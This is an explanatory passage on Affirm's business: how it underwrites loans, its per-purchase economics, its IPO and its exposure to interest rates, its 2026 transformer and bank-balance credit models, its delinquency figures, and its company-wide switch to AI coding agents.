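Underwriting means estimating how likely a borrower is to repay, and deciding on that basis whether to lend and on what terms. Affirm's president, Libor Michalek, who had been Slide's chief technology officer, described the company's method in *Affirm’s underwriting approach and advantage* (2025). For each purchase, Affirm combines three kinds of data:

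- Credit bureaus supply the person's record with other lenders.
- Affirm's own files show how the person repaid earlier Affirm loans and how many are still open.
- The checkout supplies details of the purchase, such as the amount, the merchant and the item.

Machine-learning models turn the data into risk scores. According to the prospectus, they estimate the chance of repayment month by month and then consider the loan's length and size, the merchant and the item. A decision engine applies Affirm's and the bank's rules to the scores, and either refuses the loan or offers one or more payment plans, sometimes with a down payment. Separate models check for fraud, using the delivery address and dozens of other details, and refer some orders to human investigators.

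The terms of a loan matter as much as the borrower, as an invented example shows. A customer wants to buy the $600 sofa interest-free, and the models estimate a 1% chance each month that she will stop paying for good. She has a 99% chance of making the first payment, about a 98% chance of making the second (0.99 × 0.99), and so on. To find how much it can expect to collect, Affirm multiplies each payment by the chance she makes it and adds up the results. The expected loss is the rest of the $600.

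| Plan | Chance that she pays in full | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 payments of $200 | 97% | $12 |
| 6 payments of $100 | 94% | $21 |
| 12 payments of $50 | 89% | $38 |
| $150 down, then 6 payments of $75 | 94% | $15 |

If the rules allowed an expected loss of up to $20 on this purchase, the engine would offer her the three-month plan, or the six-month plan with $150 down. A lender that offered only the six-month loan with no down payment would turn her away.

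Each repayment or default then becomes an example for training the next model, which Michalek says is always under development. Affirm's own records have become more useful as customers return. Repeat customers made 92% of purchases in the year to June 2024, up from 79% two years earlier. The results still arrive late, as chargebacks did at PayPal. If a customer misses the last payment on a 12-month loan, Affirm does not charge off the loan until month 16. But its average loan lasts only about five months, so Affirm learns faster than a mortgage lender could.

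Credit-bureau data can also miss debts. Affirm told the senators that, as far as it knew, no other major buy now, pay later company reported all its US loans to the bureaus. A customer with several unpaid loans from Affirm's rivals could therefore look safer than she is.

A credit card issuer, by contrast, typically assesses the applicant once and grants a standing limit of, say, $5,000. If the customer falls behind on other debts a year later, she can keep spending up to that limit until the issuer notices and lowers it. Affirm decides again at her next purchase and can refuse the new loan.

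Michalek credits this approach for delinquency rates that are a quarter to a third of those on credit cards. Other differences may explain part of the gap. Affirm's loans usually end within months, while card debt can last for years. A fast-growing lender also has many new loans with no payment due yet, and these lower its delinquency rate, much as PayPal's growth hid its fraud losses in 2000.

### What Affirm keeps from $100

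Gross merchandise volume (GMV) is the total value of purchases made through Affirm in a period. Affirm (2026) reported GMV of $14.1 billion and revenue of $1.17 billion for the quarter to June 2026. The table shows the company's reported revenue and costs as a share of GMV.

| April–June 2026 | Per $100 of purchases |
|---|---|
| Interest from customers | $4.03 |
| Merchant fees | $2.15 |
| Gains on selling loans | $1.17 |
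| Card fees | $0.61 |
| Fees for collecting payments on sold loans | $0.33 |
| Total revenue | $8.29 |
| Provision for loans expected to go bad | $1.59 |
| Processing payments and serving customers | $1.13 |
| Cost of borrowing the money it lends | $0.84 |
| Losses on buying loans from partner banks | $0.54 |
| Total funding, loss and processing costs | $4.10 |
| Left before other expenses | $4.19 |

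Affirm takes a loss on buying a loan when it pays the bank more than the loan's market value. For example, it may pay the full amount for an interest-free loan that an investor would value at less.

If loan losses rose by $1 per $100, the $4.19 would fall 24% to $3.19, and Affirm would need about 31% more purchases to make up the difference. Technology, marketing and administration cost another $3.14, so its operating profit would drop from $1.05 to 5 cents. The provision for bad loans would have to rise by 63% for this to happen, which would take a serious failure of underwriting or a bad recession. PayPal lost 42 cents on every $100 it moved in 2001.

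### Peloton, the flotation and rising interest rates

As Affirm grew, Levchin began advising the government on consumer lending. In September 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, appointed him to its Consumer Advisory Board for three years. The other new members included an executive from the card company Discover and an officer of the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group. The board could make only non-binding recommendations (McGuireWoods, 2015). In December 2021 the CFPB opened an inquiry into Affirm and other buy now, pay later companies. Affirm said it welcomed the inquiry.

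Affirm found most of its customers through merchants. It signed Walmart in 2019 and partnered in 2020 with Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops. By September 2020 more than 6,500 merchants offered its loans. One of them, the exercise bike company Peloton, brought in 28% of Affirm's revenue in the year to June 2020, while the next nine merchants together brought in about 7%. Peloton's equipment started at $1,895, according to Front Office Sports, and buyers could pay in interest-free instalments. Demand jumped when the pandemic kept people at home, but Affirm warned investors in its prospectus that the increase might not last and that losing Peloton would seriously harm its business.

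Affirm had planned to go public in December 2020, but delays at the US securities regulator pushed the offering into January, Fortune (2021) reported. The company first proposed a price of $33 to $38 a share, then sold 24.6 million shares at $49, raising $1.2 billion. The share price doubled within a day of its debut on 13 January 2021, which made Levchin's stake worth about $2.5 billion. His salary was $10,000 a year. The board also granted him options on up to 12.5 million shares, which he could earn only if the share price rose enough within five years. The first batch required a rise of 34%, and the last a price of about $372.

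New partners made Affirm less dependent on Peloton. Affirm began working with Amazon in August 2021 and with Target later that year. Its gross merchandise volume (GMV) grew from $4.6 billion in the year ending June 2020 to $15.5 billion in the year ending June 2022. But Affirm still relied on a few large companies, with its top five partners bringing in 42% of GMV in the quarter ending June 2026.

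Affirm was still losing money when interest rates began to rise in 2022. It borrows much of the money it lends, so higher rates increase its costs. On a five-month loan, each extra percentage point costs about 42 cents per $100. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by more than four points in the year to February 2023, which would add well over $1.50 per $100 if Affirm's borrowing costs rose by the same amount. Affirm could not pass on the full increase quickly, because its merchant contracts ran for one to three years and customers on interest-free plans paid nothing extra. Investors who bought its loans also offered less for them. In February 2023, Affirm laid off 19% of its staff and closed its cryptocurrency unit.

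That year it also began to promote the Affirm Card, a debit card that lets customers pay at once or split a purchase into instalments. Affirm had already offered single-use virtual cards for shops it had no agreement with, and the new card made purchases from such shops routine, including in physical stores. Affirm makes a new underwriting decision each time a customer asks to pay in instalments. It usually earns less from the shop's side of these purchases, because it gets a share of the card fee instead of a negotiated merchant fee, but it does not have to sign up each shop first.

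In June 2024 Apple announced that US customers would be able to apply for Affirm loans through Apple Pay, and it closed its own instalment service. Affirm's gross merchandise volume reached $26.6 billion in the year to June 2024, and its accumulated losses since 2012 were about $3.1 billion.

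## Affirm's new credit models and AI-written software, 2025–2026

In January 2026, Affirm began to consider some customers' bank balances in its underwriting, and in September it started using an underwriting model that learns from the order of events in a credit history.

### Live bank balances

A credit-bureau record shows a person's debts but usually not their income or savings. Affirm's models now also use current account balances and the money moving in and out of those accounts. Affirm first applied this method to Affirm Card users who had linked an outside bank account or opened an Affirm Money Account, and planned to extend it to other customers who chose to link a bank account (Affirm, 2026). The company had mentioned "first successful efforts" with the method two months earlier in its *FQ1’26 Shareholder Letter*.

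Suppose two customers with identical credit records each want to spread a $600 purchase over six months. Only their bank data shows that one usually has $900 left just before payday while the other has $40, partly because she pays $250 a month to instalment lenders that do not report to the credit bureaus. A $100 monthly payment would be easy for the first customer but could overdraw the second one's account.

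In its January announcement, Affirm reported an early average increase of about 12% among customers whose purchasing power rose. That average leaves out customers whose purchasing power fell or stayed the same, so it does not show whether Affirm lent more overall. Affirm also did not report whether these customers repaid more reliably. People with healthy bank accounts may be more willing to link them, which would make the method look better than it is.

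### Reading a credit history in order

The September model is a transformer, a type of neural network that language models use to process words. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), it learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, and Affirm has used it to approve some people who have no FICO score.

A few days later, PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) described two people with the same number of missed payments, one recovering from a bad year and the other just getting into trouble. The table gives invented figures for two such borrowers, Ana and Ben.

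| Missed payments | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A score based only on the total would treat them alike. Suppose Ana has a 0.5% chance each month of stopping payment for good, and Ben has a 4% chance. On a loan of six $100 payments, the lender should expect to lose about $10 on Ana and $79 on Ben. If it can't tell them apart, it expects to lose about $45 on each. With the $20 limit from the earlier sofa example, it would refuse both, while a lender that could tell them apart would approve Ana.

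Real credit scores are less crude than this. FICO gives recent missed payments more weight than old ones, and a programmer could easily write a rule that counts only the last six months. A transformer's advantage is that nobody has to choose the pattern beforehand. It takes in a dated list of events and learns from old loans how each event changes the meaning of the others. For example, a missed payment after three new loans may mean that a borrower has taken on too much, while one followed by three repaid loans may mean that she has recovered.

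Finding such patterns takes many examples, and Affirm now has far more of them. Its models drew on 7.5 million loans when the company went public, and its customers made about 525 million transactions in the five years to June 2026.

Levchin told investors in November that the model had raised approvals by roughly two to three percentage points without additional losses, according to AlphaSense's *Affirm Holdings Inc Earnings*, a summary of the call. The summary doesn't include the overall approval rate, the loss rate for the newly approved customers or how Affirm tested the model.

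The loss rate for the new customers matters most, because the company-wide rate would barely reflect them. Suppose Affirm used to approve 700 of every 1,000 applicants, and 3.5% of those borrowers defaulted. If it now approves 25 more and 10% of them default, the overall rate rises only to about 3.7%.

November was also early to judge losses. PYMNTS reported the launch on 17 September. If a customer took out a loan with monthly payments that day and never paid anything, she would miss her first payment in mid-October, but Affirm would not charge off the loan until mid-February 2027. Levchin may have been relying on earlier trials or on early signs such as missed first payments. Tests on old loans could not establish what the losses would be, because Affirm doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

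A transformer may also make it harder for Affirm to give the reasons for rejection that US law requires. A clear reason, such as "You missed three payments in six months," is harder to give when a network has weighed hundreds of events together.

### Record profits and a tax adjustment

Affirm became consistently profitable while making these changes. The table combines figures from Affirm's *FQ4’26 Shareholder Letter* with results for the following quarter, which the company reported on 5 November 2026.

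| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMV | $36.7 billion | $50.2 billion | $14.1 billion | about $14.5 billion |
| Revenue | $3.22 billion | $4.26 billion | $1.17 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Operating income | –$87 million | $417 million | $147 million | – |
| Net income | $52 million | $1,930 million | $1,617 million | $164 million |

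The $1.6 billion profit for April to June came mostly from a tax adjustment. A company can use past losses to reduce future tax bills, but it can count the saving as an asset only if it will probably earn enough profit to use it. Affirm had lost money for most of its history, so it had set an allowance against these tax assets. After a year of steady profits, it released the allowance on most of its US tax assets, which added their value to net income. Levchin called the result "ludicrous". Operating income, which excludes tax, is a better guide to the business. It was $147 million for the quarter and $417 million for the year.

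dpa-AFX's *Affirm Holdings, Inc. Reveals Increase In Q1 Profit* (2026) reported net income of $164 million for July to September, about twice the $81 million of a year earlier. Revenue and profit beat analysts' forecasts, but the shares fell 10.4% right after the announcement, according to StockStory's *Affirm’s (NASDAQ:AFRM) Q3 CY2026* (2026).

Daniel Perlin of RBC Capital called the quarter strong but cut his share price target from $96 to $83, citing more late payments, larger provisions for bad loans and higher funding costs (AktienCheck's *Affirm Aktie* (2026)). Affirm's finance chief attributed part of the larger provision to experiments with approvals in September. A lender books a loan's expected losses when it makes the loan but earns the interest over the following months, so approving more people reduces profit at first even if the loans turn out well.

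### How many borrowers fall behind

At the end of June 2026, 2.5% of Affirm's monthly loans were at least 30 days late, excluding loans for Peloton equipment and Affirm's short interest-free plans. Affirm expects to write off about 3.5% of the value of recent monthly loans, and less than 1% for plans with four payments. The 3.5% is higher than the late rate because it includes every loan in a group that eventually goes bad, while the late rate includes only loans that are late on a single date. An abandoned loan is included in the late rate for only three months, from day 30 until Affirm writes it off on day 120.

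The late rate has been rising slowly. It was 0.29 percentage points higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 0.19 points higher in June. Affirm's *FQ3'26 Shareholder Letter* attributes about half of the March increase to customers using larger tax refunds to pay off loans, which left fewer good loans in the total. Asked in May whether borrowers were struggling, Levchin said "we are not seeing deterioration", according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Earnings Put Consumer Credit, Private Credit in Focus*. He also called credit "a setting we choose", meaning Affirm can accept more late payments in return for more business.

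AktienCheck put the latest increase in the share of loans that were late at 0.35 points but did not know the comparison period. The rate usually rises over the summer, and in 2025 it rose by 0.45 points between June and September. If the 0.35-point increase is also measured from June, the rate rose less in the summer of 2026 than in the previous one, and reached about 2.9%. If it is measured from September 2025, the rate was about 3.1%, and the annual increase was the largest of the three known for the year.

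### The comparison with credit cards

Michalek said Affirm's delinquency rates are a quarter to a third of those on credit cards, citing unspecified data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Affirm's rate was then around 2.5%, which would put the card rate at 7.5% to 10%. But according to Federal Reserve figures, only about 3% of banks' card loans were at least 30 days late in early 2025. Some of the New York Fed's measures, which are based on credit reports, are much higher because they include debts that banks have already written off. Affirm's rate excludes such debts.

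Affirm also writes off loans sooner, after 120 days, while card issuers generally wait 180. An abandoned debt therefore counts as at least 30 days late for 90 days at Affirm and 150 days at a card issuer. With the same borrowers and balances, the card issuer would report two-thirds more late debt. Affirm's growth also lowers its reported late rate, but by less. If its late loans are three months older than the rest on average, growth of 36% a year would make a true rate of 2.7% look like 2.5%.

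Affirm's late rate does not show that its borrowers are three or four times safer than card users, because its losses look worse over a full year. Its average loan lasts about five months, so it can lend the same dollar about 2.4 times a year. If it loses 3.5% each time, it loses about 8% of its average loan balance in a year, or somewhat less, since monthly loans last longer than the average. In early 2025, banks were writing off 4% to 5% of card balances a year. Affirm can afford higher losses because it earns merchant fees and interest each time it lends the money again.

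### Borrowers with several loans

Losses can also be low when borrowers are in trouble elsewhere in their finances, since someone may repay Affirm on time by falling behind on rent or a credit card. In its January 2025 study, *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt*, the CFPB found that about 63% of buy now, pay later borrowers had multiple such loans at once at some point in the year, and a third borrowed from more than one company. It also found that most of these loans went to people with subprime credit scores or worse.

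Critics worry particularly about loans for everyday spending. After the lender Klarna announced a partnership with the food delivery company DoorDash in March 2025, the financial adviser Douglas Boneparth called "eat now, pay later" an "awful trap" (Fortune (2025)).

In its reply to the five senators, Affirm argued that its customers are less risky than the industry's. It said 69% had near-prime scores or better, compared with 35% in the CFPB's data, and about 12% were in the lowest band, compared with almost 45%. These figures address the point about credit scores but do not show how many loans each customer has.

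Affirm's active customers are borrowing more often, averaging 7.0 transactions in the year to June 2026, up from 3.0 in the year to June 2022. The average purchase became smaller, but annual spending per customer rose from about $1,100 to $1,800.

The main information Affirm still lacks about its customers is what they owe to rivals, and it has tried to get the industry to share it. Affirm reports all loans made since 1 April 2025 to the credit bureau Experian, and all those since 1 May 2025 to TransUnion. It also gave FICO data for a 12-month study of more than 500,000 people with new Affirm loans. When FICO simulated adding the loans to their credit files, over 85% of them saw their scores move by less than 10 points. Among people who had recently taken out five or more Affirm loans, most scores rose or stayed the same. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 FICO announced a new score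 that includes buy now, pay later loans.

The study suggests that reporting the loans would not harm most borrowers' credit scores. It is weaker evidence that the loans themselves are harmless, because it tested a change in scoring and did not compare people's finances with and without the loans. Affirm's reports help other lenders more than they help Affirm. Affirm could see some of its rivals' loans through linked bank accounts, where the payments appear as withdrawals.

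### Software written by agents

In early 2026 Affirm's engineers spent a full week switching to coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over many steps with little human direction. Levchin wanted to show that a company with millions of lines of human-written code could benefit from them as well as a new startup could. As evidence, he used a chart of the pull requests merged each week, which are sets of code changes that programmers or agents propose and the company accepts into its shared software. In May he told shareholders that agent-written code had overtaken the rest "essentially overnight".

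VectorShift's summary of the May earnings call put the cost of the tools at a few million dollars a quarter, while Affirm was spending roughly $200 million a quarter on technology and data. In August, Affirm reported that the full cost of each feature it released had fallen by about 30% in six months.

The number of merged pull requests measures activity. One pull request may add a new payment plan while another fixes a typo, and AI agents make it easy to produce many small ones. A team might merge 100 pull requests and release 10 new features a month. With agents, it might merge 300 but release only 12 features, a 20% increase, because the same people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

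Cost per feature is a better measure because customers can use a feature. If features are as large as before, a budget that used to pay for ten now pays for about 14. That would be a big improvement in six months, though far from the tenfold gain that Levchin considers "entirely plausible". But if engineers now divide the same work into smaller features, each one costs less without saving Affirm money. Affirm's accounts don't show which explanation is right, since its technology spending rose 31% in the year to the June quarter, almost as fast as revenue. A stronger test would compare similar projects from before and after the switch, including the errors that customers later found. Errors matter especially at a lender, where a small fault could result in thousands of people being charged the wrong interest.

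Levchin wrote in May that he expected the engineering team to grow modestly despite its use of agents, because Affirm had always had more ideas than engineers to carry them out. On that view, each engineer becomes more valuable as software gets cheaper to produce. The argument holds as long as Affirm has enough worthwhile projects left, which is more plausible for a company growing by more than 30% a year than for one with flat sales.

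### Shopping agents and experimental projects

Levchin also expects AI agents to do some shopping for people. On the November call, Affirm's managers said that agents would look for the best deals and that merchants would offer promotions to attract them. They argued that this would favour loans with clear, predictable costs, especially interest-free ones. Affirm is building software that would let merchants and agents apply such offers automatically, and Levchin said that brands were already paying for promotions on about a million products in its app.

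An agent that compares prices well could also hurt Affirm, because about 72% of its GMV comes from loans that charge interest. On the $600 sofa, six months at 20% costs the buyer about $35 in interest. If she could borrow elsewhere at 12%, she would save $14, which an agent would find but a person in a hurry at checkout might miss. Affirm's managers acknowledged other risks, including purchases that nobody wanted and fraud by agents. Affirm would then have to determine whether a customer had authorised her agent to borrow, a problem similar to the one PayPal had with stolen cards.

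Coca-Cola elected Levchin to its board in October 2025. In August 2026, he announced that he would spend much more time with zt1, a very small team at Affirm that reports directly to him and builds early versions of what he called "some of our craziest" ideas. zt1 resembles HVF, but it is inside a public company. To free up his time, Levchin promoted the chief operating officer, Michael Linford, to president alongside Michalek and added legal affairs, compliance, revenue and international markets to Linford's duties. Levchin remains chief executive, and both presidents report to him.
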